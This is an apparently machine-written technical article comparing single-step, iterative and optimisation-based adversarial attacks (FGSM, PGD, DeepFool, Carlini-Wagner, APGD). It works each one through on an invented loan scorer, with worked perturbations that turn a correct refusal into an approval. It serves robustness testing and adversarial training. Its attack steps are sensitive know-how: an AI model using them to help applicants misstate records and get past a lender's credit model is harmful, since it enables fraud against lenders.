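# Single-step, iterative and optimisation-based adversarial attacks compared: cost, reliability and closeness to the decision boundary

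## What are these attacks trying to do, and how can they be compared?

An adversarial attack slightly alters an input so that a trained model makes a wrong decision about it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change added to the original is the perturbation, written δ. Early research focused on image classifiers, where a pixel change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Models that process financial records have the same weakness, and the people described in those records often have a reason to exploit it.

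In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) studied peer-to-peer lending, where applicants can misstate the data they supply. Their attacks could change only mutable features, the fields that an applicant could plausibly alter. These attacks included the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool. FGSM, the standard single-step attack, changes the input once. PGD, the standard iterative attack, makes many small changes within a fixed limit. DeepFool moves towards the nearest point at which the decision flips. It belongs with the optimisation-based attacks, the best known of which is the Carlini-Wagner attack. Exact solvers, which are among the most computationally demanding methods, find the smallest perturbation that flips the decision and prove that none is smaller.

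In this literature, a change to an input counts as "small" if it is small after the features are rescaled, by a measure that the attacker or tester chooses. *TabAttackBench*, by He, Ouyang and colleagues, gives an example from the German Credit dataset in which a 64-year-old asks for 2,384 marks over 24 months and the model predicts repayment. When the loan is raised to 4,606 marks, the term to 31.3 months, and the age lowered to 58.6, the model predicts default. The paper calls such changes minor, though a loan officer would notice that the loan had almost doubled.

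All the attacks named so far are white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters to compute its gradients. An applicant rarely has access to those parameters, but a lender testing its own model does. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that an outsider can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the original.

### A loan scorer with two features

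A classifier turns an input into a score and the score into a decision. An invented loan scorer, small enough to work through by hand, shows the parts. It reads an applicant's income and credit utilisation, the share of available credit already in use, both rescaled to comparable axes. Let u be the change in scaled income and v the change in scaled utilisation. The straight version of the scorer is

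$$z = -0.22 + 3u - 4v$$

and the curved version is

$$z = -0.22 + 3u - 4v - 60u^2.$$

The lender approves the loan when z is positive. The applicant starts at u = v = 0 with a score of −0.22, so the lender refuses. Suppose this applicant would default, so the refusal is correct. An attack then succeeds if it gets the loan approved.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the model switches from one decision to the other, here the points where z = 0. It is a straight line in the first version and a parabola in the second.

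The gradient of the score lists how fast z changes as each feature rises. For the straight version it is (3, −4) everywhere, so more income raises the score, more utilisation lowers it, and utilisation has the larger effect. For the curved version it is (3 − 120u, −4), which also equals (3, −4) at the applicant's record. The two scorers therefore have the same score and gradient at the starting point, and an attack that uses only those values cannot distinguish them. They differ further out, where extra income lowers the curved score once u passes 0.025.

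Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss rather than of the score. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. A common choice converts the score z into a probability of approval, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct decision. At the start p is 0.445, so the correct decision, refusal, has probability 0.555 and the loss is 0.589. On the boundary the loss is 0.693. Training adjusts the parameters on fixed data to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. The attack therefore needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which at the start is 0.445 × (3, −4), or about (1.34, −1.78).

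### How large is a change?

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner describe three that are widely used. L0 is the number of features changed, L2 is the straight-line length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. For example, if δ = (0.03, −0.04), the applicant overstates scaled income by 0.03 and understates utilisation by 0.04. The L0 size of this change is 2, its L2 size is 0.05 and its L∞ size is 0.04. It raises the straight score to 0.03, so the lender approves, but it raises the curved score only to −0.024, so the lender still refuses.

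The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. With two features, an L2 budget allows every point in a disc around the original record, and an L∞ budget allows every point in a square. Because the scorer is so small, its nearest boundary points can be worked out exactly:

| Norm | Straight version: smallest sufficient change | Curved version: smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|---|
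| L2 | 0.044, at u = 0.026, v = −0.035 | 0.049, at u = 0.015, v = −0.047 |
| L∞ | 0.031, at u = 0.031, v = −0.031 | 0.046, at u = 0.025, v = −0.046 |
| L0 | 1 feature, for example v = −0.055 | 1 feature, v = −0.055 |

These changes end exactly on the boundary, so a slightly larger change leads to approval. The nearest boundary point depends on the norm, so "the closest adversarial example" has no definite meaning without a specified norm. In the curved version, the single feature changed has to be utilisation, because changing income alone raises the score to at most −0.1825, which is too low for approval.

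### Two different problems

Attacks fall into two groups according to what they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging input within a given budget. With x for the original input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, it tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest input on which the decision changes. With f for the model's decision, its problem is

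$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x).$$

In both cases x + δ must also stay within the range of valid inputs.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) showed that FGSM and PGD both attempt the first problem, FGSM in a single step and PGD in many. The same maximisation is part of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it withstands them. The attacker changes the input to raise the loss, and the trainer then adjusts the parameters to lower it. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack address the second problem. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, sorts these four attacks in the same way, as do He and colleagues.

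The family names can mislead, because PGD is also an optimisation method and DeepFool also takes repeated steps. It is more useful to group attacks by the problem they solve, since that determines where an attack should stop. For an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.05 on the straight scorer, the most damaging input is u = 0.05, v = −0.05, which scores 0.13, well inside the approval region. A minimum-norm attack under the same norm should stop at 0.031, where the score is barely above zero, because it looks for the smallest change that gets approval.

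The second problem is harder to handle because its constraint depends on a decision that is either "approve" or "refuse", with no slope between them. As Cinà and colleagues point out, gradient descent therefore cannot work on the constraint directly. The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the constraint with a smooth penalty, and DeepFool replaces the boundary with a straight approximation.

Still, a perfect method for one problem would also solve the other. If an attacker could solve the fixed-budget problem at every ε, a binary search would find the smallest ε at which the decision changes, which is the minimum norm. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) does this with an exact solver, repeatedly checking whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance. Cinà and colleagues run a similar search with PGD and other fixed-budget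 attacks so that they can rank them alongside minimum-norm attacks.

### Cost

We count computation in queries. A query is one forward pass through the model, which computes the score, or one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Getting a gradient takes two queries because the forward pass has to come first. Elsewhere in computer security, "query" often means one submission to someone else's model, which returns no gradient.

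Counting iterations instead of queries would unfairly favour some attacks. Cinà and colleagues observe that some attacks use two queries per iteration, while others use many more because they restart from several points or tune their own settings as they run. They cap every attack at 2,000 queries, which corresponds to 1,000 steps for an attack with one forward and one backward pass per step. Query counts do not suit exact solvers, because most of their computation goes into analysing the network's equations rather than running the network, so the only fair unit for them is time on stated hardware.

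### Reliability

Most experiments report the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack produces a wrong decision. Its complement is robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack at a given budget. Neither measures how good the attack is. An attack might succeed on only 5% of inputs because it is weak, because the model is robust, or because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

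Reliability has to be a share of what was there to find:

$$\text{reliability}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{inputs on which the attack succeeds within } \varepsilon}{\text{inputs that have an adversarial example within } \varepsilon}$$

with both counts restricted to inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with. On the curved scorer, an L∞ attack that comes back empty-handed at ε = 0.05 has missed something, since a change of 0.046 is enough. At ε = 0.04 there is nothing to miss.

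An attack's reliability is hard to measure because it is hard to determine how many inputs have an adversarial example to find. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, separates auditing, which can find adversarial examples but proves nothing when it fails, from verification, which can rule them out but takes much more computation. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a budget is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. This means that no known algorithm answers the question quickly in every case. The paper calls an attack exact if it succeeds whenever a solution exists, and heuristic otherwise. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are all heuristic.

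On small networks, an exact solver can supply the denominator for reliability, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but would misclassify after some perturbation within the budget. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, determined whether such a perturbation exists for every test image on several classifiers of handwritten digits. For one of them, at an L∞ budget of 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the true error under attack was 4.38% and PGD reached 4.11%. The classifier got 1.89% of the images wrong with no attack, and subtracting those from both figures leaves 2.22 out of 2.49, a reliability of 89% rather than the 94% given by the raw figures. For a network of the same design trained for a budget of 0.4, the same calculation gives 57%.

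When no solver can determine which inputs are vulnerable, researchers usually pool many attacks and count an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. The pool may still miss some vulnerable inputs. The denominator of each attack's success rate is then too small, which makes every attack in the pool look more reliable than it is.

### Boundary alignment

Boundary alignment is how closely a perturbation matches the shortest route to the decision boundary, in length and in direction. It has no standard definition, and two measures together cover it. Write δ* for the shortest sufficient perturbation and n for the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, at the point where δ* ends. Then

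$$\text{length ratio} = \frac{\|\delta\|_p}{\|\delta^*\|_p}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\delta \cdot n}{\|\delta\|_2\,\|n\|_2}.$$

The length ratio is 1 when an attack finds the smallest perturbation that works, and larger when it succeeds with a longer one. Carlini and colleagues measured it on a small digit classifier, where the Carlini-Wagner attack's L∞ perturbations were on average within about 12% of the proven minimum. That average covers only the 38 of 90 cases on which their solver finished. Marro and Lombardi took the shortest perturbation that any of seven attacks found for each input, and these were on average 2% to 5% longer than the exact minimum.

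The raw ratio is unfair to fixed-budget attacks, because their objective does not favour shorter perturbations within the budget. The remedy is to search for the smallest budget at which the attack still succeeds and use the length of the perturbation found there.

The cosine is 1 when the perturbation points along the normal. It suits the L2 norm, because the shortest L2 route to a smooth boundary always meets it at a right angle. The shortest L∞ route on the straight scorer runs diagonally and has a cosine of 0.99, so even an optimal L∞ attack can have a cosine below 1.

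Other papers measure the angle differently. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses the normal at the point where the perturbation itself crosses the boundary. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the cosine between the gradient at the original input and the gradient at the boundary point that DeepFool returns. This cosine describes the model more than the attack.

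The three measures can give different results even with only two features. Suppose the applicant facing the curved scorer lowers utilisation by 0.055 and leaves income unchanged. The length ratio is 1.11. The cosine between this change and the boundary normal is 0.96 at the nearest boundary point, but 0.80 at the point where the applicant crosses. The cosine between the two gradients is about 0.78 whatever the applicant does. It would be 0.94 with the gradient at the nearest boundary point, but DeepFool ends near u = 0.026, v = −0.046 instead.

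We can compute the normal at the crossing point without knowing δ*. However, a perturbation can score a perfect 1 by meeting the boundary at a right angle at a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore treat the right angle as a necessary but not sufficient condition for the shortest perturbation. The nearest-point cosine avoids this problem, but it can be used only when δ* is known, either from an exact solver or because the model is as small as the loan scorer.

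Comparisons should also report length and direction separately. On a straight boundary, the length ratio is the reciprocal of the cosine, so the same cut in utilisation, with a cosine of 0.80, has a length ratio of 1.25. On the curved boundary, this rule would give a ratio of about 1.05 for a cosine of 0.96, but the true ratio is 1.11.

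## How does a one-step attack work, and when is one step enough?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes one step. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, finds the perturbation within the allowed size that maximises this approximation, and uses it against the real model. The attack works as long as the real loss is close enough to linear over the length of the step.

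### Deriving the step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Close to the original input x, the loss nearly coincides with its tangent plane:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \;\approx\; L(x,\,y) + g\cdot\delta \;=\; L(x,\,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker can only influence the sum. An L∞ budget gives every feature its own allowance of ε, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Each term is largest when the feature moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient, which gives

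$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

This step increases the linear approximation of the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. It uses only the sign of each component, so a feature with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

For the loan applicant, g is about (1.34, −1.78), so with a budget of 0.05 the step is (+0.05, −0.05). The applicant overstates income and understates utilisation by the same amount. Computing the step takes two queries, and a third shows whether the decision has changed.

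An L2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, so the features have to share it. The product g·δ equals the two lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between them. It is therefore largest when δ points along the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Researchers call this version the fast gradient method. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses it as a baseline that needs little compute for attacks on models that recover messages from noisy signals. For the loan applicant, an L2 budget of 0.05 gives the step (0.03, −0.04), which changes utilisation more than income.

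Both formulas follow from one rule. The best step raises the tangent plane's value by ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value g·δ can take when δ has size 1 or less. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states that the dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is therefore its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1, the sum of absolute values. If the budget limits the L1 size, the best step puts the whole change on the feature with the largest gradient. L0 has no counterpart, because a limit on the number of changed features does not limit how far each one moves.

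### Why one step is optimal for a linear model

Logistic regression, a common model for credit scorecards, computes a weighted sum of the features, z = w·x + b, and converts it into a probability. The straight loan scorer is an example. FGSM is exact for such models.

A perturbation δ changes the score z by exactly w·δ. If refusal is the correct decision, the loss is log(1 + e^z), which rises with z, so the most damaging perturbation maximises w·δ. The gradient of the loss is p·w, where p is the probability of approval. Since p is positive, the gradient has the same signs as w, and FGSM moves by ε sign(w). This raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, the largest increase possible within the budget.

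It follows that the applicant can reach the boundary only if ε‖w‖₁ is at least as large as the distance of the score from zero. The least sufficient budget is

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \frac{|z|}{\|w\|_1},$$

and the same formula holds, with the signs reversed, when approval is the correct decision. On the straight scorer it gives 0.22/7, or about 0.031. For an L2 budget the denominator becomes ‖w‖₂, and the result is 0.22/5 = 0.044. *DeepFool* (2015) obtains the L2 solution geometrically, by projecting the input onto the nearest boundary plane.

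At a budget of 0.05, FGSM therefore finds the most damaging input, which scores 0.13. But because FGSM always uses the whole budget, the perturbation is about 1.6 times as large as needed for approval. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library of attacks and defences, including a version of FGSM that raises ε in equal increments until the decision changes. The gradient at the original input does not depend on ε, so each further trial needs only one more forward pass. With increments of 0.01, this version would stop at 0.04 on the straight scorer.

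The L∞ result still holds when features have limits on their valid values. If utilisation can fall by only 0.02 before it reaches zero, the attacker reduces that change to 0.02 and keeps the other changes the same. Under an L2 budget, reducing one change leaves some of the budget unused, which could go to other features, so the clipped step may no longer be the best.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an L∞ budget of 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. FGSM is exact for a linear model, so no other attack within that budget could have raised the error rate further.

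Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, give a version of the result for any norm and any convex loss, and note that PGD reduces to FGSM on linear models. If the two attacks perform equally well on loan data, one possible reason is that the model is nearly linear. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, also work through logistic regression with the dual norm, but their final formula for inputs labelled 1 has a sign error. It adds the attack term to the score instead of subtracting it.

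The proof assumes that the model chooses between only two classes. Suppose a linear model instead sorts applicants into five credit grades. The gradient of the usual loss combines the weights of all four wrong grades, but the nearest boundary separates the applicant's current grade from only one of them. One step along this gradient can therefore miss the nearest boundary, even though every boundary is flat.

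The formula for ε* also explains why models with many inputs are easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if n features have weights of average size m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though each feature still moves by only ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this estimate for neural networks. Layers with more inputs typically have smaller weights, so at the start of training the shift grows only with the square root of n.

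### What goes wrong on the curved scorer

The curved scorer has the same gradient at the applicant's record, so FGSM makes the same move, (+0.05, −0.05). This time the score is −0.02 and the lender still refuses, although other moves within the budget would succeed. If the applicant lowers utilisation by 0.05, any rise in income between about 0.008 and 0.042 leads to approval. A rise of 0.025 gives the highest score, 0.0175.

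The attack fails because the income gradient changes sign at u = 0.025, halfway through the step. The first half of the income change adds 0.0375 to the score, and the second half subtracts the same amount. That leaves only the change in utilisation to help the applicant, and it is slightly too small.

FGSM fails on this applicant at every budget, although a change of 0.046 is enough. Along FGSM's diagonal path, the score is −0.22 + 7ε − 60ε², which peaks at about −0.016 when ε is 0.058 and then falls. Raising ε gradually, as the Toolbox version does, would also fail because it searches the same path.

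*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) identifies a related weakness, which is that FGSM moves by a fixed amount and so leaves most of the allowed region unexplored. With two features the region is a square, and FGSM can land only on a corner unless a gradient is exactly zero. The best point for this applicant lies partway along an edge.

The L2 step does better here because it changes income less. It gets the loan approved once its length reaches about 0.059, while the shortest step that works has length 0.049. For budgets between those two values, an adversarial example exists but the L2 step doesn't find it.

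### Bounding the error

Taylor's theorem limits how far a smooth loss can depart from its tangent plane. Let β be the greatest curvature of the loss, in any direction, at any point along the step. Then, for n features and an L∞ budget of ε,

$$\bigl|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\,\bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,\|\delta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,n\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

The gain predicted by FGSM is proportional to ε, while the bound on the prediction's error is proportional to ε². Halving ε therefore halves the predicted gain but cuts the error bound to a quarter. This makes a single step most reliable over short distances, provided the boundary is close enough to reach.

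The same bound applies to the score. The curved scorer has β = 120, so the bound on the error is 0.3 for the step at budget 0.05. The actual error is 0.15, the difference between the predicted score (0.13) and the true score (−0.02). The bound is twice the actual error because it applies the maximum curvature in every direction, while this scorer curves only along income.

If β is known throughout the allowed region, the bound can also show when an attack failed because no adversarial example exists. No perturbation within the budget can raise the curved score above −0.22 + 7ε + 120ε². This is negative for every ε below about 0.0226, so no adversarial example exists at those budgets. There are also none between 0.0226 and 0.046, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

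Many networks use ReLU units, which make the score piecewise linear. Curvature is zero inside each piece and undefined where the pieces meet, so β is no use. A substitute bound is ε times the largest change in the gradient along the step, measured by summing the absolute changes over all features. On the curved scorer, the income gradient changes from 3 to −3, and this bound is again 0.3.

The loss function adds some curvature, but much of it is harmless. You and Lee prove that the curvature of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is at most ½ with respect to the model's raw scores. On the straight scorer, the tangent plane predicts a loss of 0.745 after the step, and the true loss is 0.760. FGSM still finds the best perturbation because the loss always rises with the score. The failure on the curved scorer comes from curvature in the score itself, which You and Lee's limit does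 not cover.

### How flat are real networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and offered FGSM's success as evidence. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the first-order (linear) term outweighed the higher-order terms in their experiments.

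*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the premise that the network is linear around the input. It found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of the network's linear regions, and typically more than a path in a random direction did. The network therefore isn't strictly linear around the input. The finding is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because a function made of many small linear pieces can still be nearly linear overall.

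Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured the shortfall more directly on Inception v3, a large photo classifier. They used a variant of FGSM that moves towards the class the model considers least likely. Over 1,000 images, it achieved on average 19% of the highest loss found by an iterative attack. (The paper says "within 19%", but it treats a fall to 7% on another model as a deterioration, so the figure must be the share achieved.) The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was only 0.13. Even so, one step raised the classifier's error rate from 22.0% to 69.6%. An attack that falls well short of the maximum loss can still cross the decision boundary if the boundary is close.

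*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM takes little compute but underestimates worst-case vulnerability. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), FGSM results are useful mainly as a warning of misleading gradients, which are the probable cause when one step succeeds where many fail.

### Starting from a random point

Tramèr and colleagues found gradients of this kind in models trained on one-step attacks. The loss curved sharply around each training image, so the gradient at the image said little about the loss further away. Their remedy, R+FGSM, takes a small random step before computing the gradient:

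$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla L(x',\,y)\bigr),$$

where r is random noise, centred on zero, and α is smaller than ε. The two moves together stay within the budget, and the attack still computes only one gradient.

They tested the idea with the least-likely-class variant at an L∞ budget of 16/256, using half of that budget for the random step. The table gives error rates in percent, and "hardened" means trained on one-step attacks.

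| Attack | Gradients | Inception v3 | Inception v3, hardened | Inception ResNet v2 | Inception ResNet v2, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| One step | 1 | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| Random start, one step | 1 | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Two steps | 2 | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

The hardened Inception v3 appears almost immune to plain one-step attacks, but its error rate more than doubles when the attack begins with a random step. The error rate is even higher than under the two-step attack, so for this model a random direction was a better first step than the gradient. Two gradient steps caused more errors on the other three models.

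The random start also strengthened the attack against the ordinary models. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that loss functions are generally less smooth near the data. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), however, reports that a random start weakened the one-step attack, although it was useful during training.

A random start can help or hurt on the loan scorer. With a budget of 0.05, suppose the random step is 0.03 and can go in four equally likely directions. On the curved scorer, one of them leads to (0.03, −0.03), past the point where extra income stops helping. The gradient there points back towards lower income, so the second move ends at (0.01, −0.05) with a score of 0.004, and the lender approves. The other three directions fail, so the random start raises the chance of success from zero to one in four. On the straight scorer it lowers the chance from certainty to one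 in four, because any random move in the wrong direction uses up budget that plain FGSM would have used to move in the right one.

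## What do repeated gradient steps add?

FGSM fails on the curved loan scorer because it computes the income gradient only once and keeps moving income in the same direction after the gradient's sign has changed. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can change direction when the sign does.

### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method. It starts at the original input and repeats one update:

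$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x_t,\,y))\bigr).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Each step is an FGSM step of size α from where the last one ended.

Kurakin and his co-authors used pixel values from 0 to 255, set the step size α to 1, and ran the method for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. For a budget ε of 16, this gives 20 steps, four more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget. The method stops after that many steps whether or not the decision has changed.

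PGD uses the same update but starts at a random point within the budget. (Its name includes "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.) On handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. These steps can move a pixel by up to 0.4 in total, enough to get from the centre of the allowed range to its edge but not to cross its full width of 0.6.

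Textbook projected gradient methods step along the raw gradient, so they move further where the loss is steeper. Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because it made the step size easier to choose. For an L2 budget, each step is instead a fast gradient step of length α. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes a version for L1 budgets, which changes only the features with the largest gradients.

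The projection depends on the norm. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the allowed point at the smallest straight-line distance. For an L∞ budget, the projection cuts any feature's change that exceeds ε back to ε. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo derive this rule for any box-shaped region. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. Suppose a step takes the loan applicant to (0.02, −0.06) with a budget of 0.05. The L∞ projection gives (0.02, −0.05), which leaves the change in income as it was. The L2 projection gives about (0.016, −0.047), which keeps the direction and reduces both changes.

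As with FGSM, limits on valid feature values complicate only the L2 case. Shrinking the perturbation to the L2 limit and then clipping the perturbed input to the valid range always gives an allowed point, but not always the one nearest to where the gradient step landed.

The attacker can also stop as soon as the model's decision changes, which saves queries when the aim is only to find out whether an adversarial example exists. In adversarial training, where the aim is a high loss, the attack usually runs for all its steps.

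### Five steps on the curved scorer

The table shows the basic iterative method on the curved scorer, with a step size of 0.01 and an L∞ budget of 0.05. It lists the gradient of the score at the start of each step, which has the same signs as the loss gradient.

| Step | Gradient | Income change u | Utilisation change v | Score z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | −0.220 | Refuse |
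| 1 | (3, −4) | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.156 | Refuse |
| 2 | (1.8, −4) | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.104 | Refuse |
| 3 | (0.6, −4) | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.064 | Refuse |
| 4 | (−0.6, −4) | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.024 | Refuse |
| 5 | (0.6, −4) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.016 | Approve |
| 6 | (−0.6, −4) | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.016 | Approve |

The utilisation change ends at −0.05, the same as with FGSM, but the income change differs. Extra income stops helping the attack at u = 0.025. The third step passes this point, so the fourth step reverses direction, and income then alternates between 0.02 and 0.03. The sixth step would take utilisation to −0.06, but the projection returns it to −0.05.

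Reaching approval takes eleven queries, two for each of the five gradients and one to check the final decision. FGSM takes three. On the straight scorer the extra queries make little difference, because every step points the same way and the fifth reaches the same corner as FGSM. If the attack stops at the first approval, though, the change is smaller, 0.04 instead of 0.05.

### Step size and number of steps

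With N steps of size α, no feature can move further than Nα. Five steps of 0.005 take the applicant only to (0.025, −0.025), where the score is −0.0825. Ten steps of that size reach (0.025, −0.05), the best point within the budget, with a score of 0.0175.

If the step is too large, an attack can fail no matter how many steps it takes. With α = 0.05, the first step goes to (0.05, −0.05), where the income gradient is −3. The second step therefore returns the income change to zero, where the gradient is +3 again. The income change keeps alternating between 0 and 0.05, and the score is −0.02 at both points.

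Even with a step of 0.01, the attack never reaches the best point, which matters when the budget is barely sufficient. At a budget of 0.0458, the attack alternates between two points that both score −0.0008, so the lender refuses. An income change of 0.025 would score 0.0007, enough for approval. Several papers note the general problem. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that signed steps of a fixed size may not converge even on convex problems, which have no false peaks.

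Researchers usually set α as a fraction of ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used a quarter of ε on small classifiers of clothing images, and the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. Gowal and colleagues tested the common combination of signed steps, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of about a tenth of ε, and found better settings for every model and dataset they tried. As a starting point, they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each feature, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters.

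### Momentum and the best point so far

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) adds momentum to the iterative attack, so that earlier steps influence the next one. The attack accumulates gradients from step to step and moves along the sign of the total. This is meant to steady its direction and get it past small humps in the loss.

Giving past gradients too much weight can weaken the attack. On the curved scorer, if they keep their full weight, the summed gradient for income is still positive after the current gradient has turned negative. Five steps of 0.01 then end at (0.05, −0.05), where FGSM ended, and the lender refuses. The sum turns negative only later, and the lender approves at the seventh step.

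An attack can also reach an adversarial example and then move away from it. With α = 0.04, the third step reaches (0.04, −0.05), where the score is 0.004 and the lender approves. The fourth step moves income back to zero, and the lender refuses again. An attack that runs for four steps and returns its last point would count as a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) calls this a "silent success" and detects it by checking the whole path.

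The remedy is to keep the best point found so far, which needs almost no extra computation because the attack has already scored each point. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) checks for an adversarial example at every step of every run. With two classes, the point with the highest loss is always adversarial if any point on the path is, but with ten classes it may not be. For ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong decision and a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct one, but a loss between those values can occur with either. Recording the decision as well as the loss is therefore safer.

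### How APGD chooses its step

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined these ideas in Auto-PGD (APGD). The user chooses only the number of iterations, N. The attack begins with large steps that explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress slows:

1. Set the step size to 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, and take one ordinary PGD step.
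2. At each later iteration, find where an ordinary PGD step would land. Move three quarters of the way there, add a quarter of the previous move, and project the result back into the budget.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
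5. After halving the step size, continue from the recorded best point.
6. After N iterations, return the best point.

With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They become more frequent because it takes fewer iterations to tell whether short steps are working.

On the curved scorer with a budget of 0.05, the first step size is 0.1. Starting from the original record, APGD moves to (0.05, −0.05), then to (−0.0125, −0.05), and then to about (0.019, −0.05), where the score is 0.015 and the lender approves. Without momentum, income would swing between 0.05 and −0.05 until the first checkpoint, and the lender would refuse at both values. The second halving would then reduce the step size to 0.025 and take income to its best value.

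Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 image classifiers trained to resist L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which a constant step of 2ε worked best.

### Random starts and restarts

The curved scorer has a single peak, so the starting point affects only how many steps the attack needs. If a random start raises utilisation by 0.03, five steps of 0.01 leave it only 0.02 below its original value, which is still too high for approval. Ten steps are enough from any starting point within the budget.

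A network's loss can have many peaks, and some of them may lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary for the attacker. Repeating the attack from new random points gives it more chances. If one run succeeds with probability q, then R independent runs succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^R.$$

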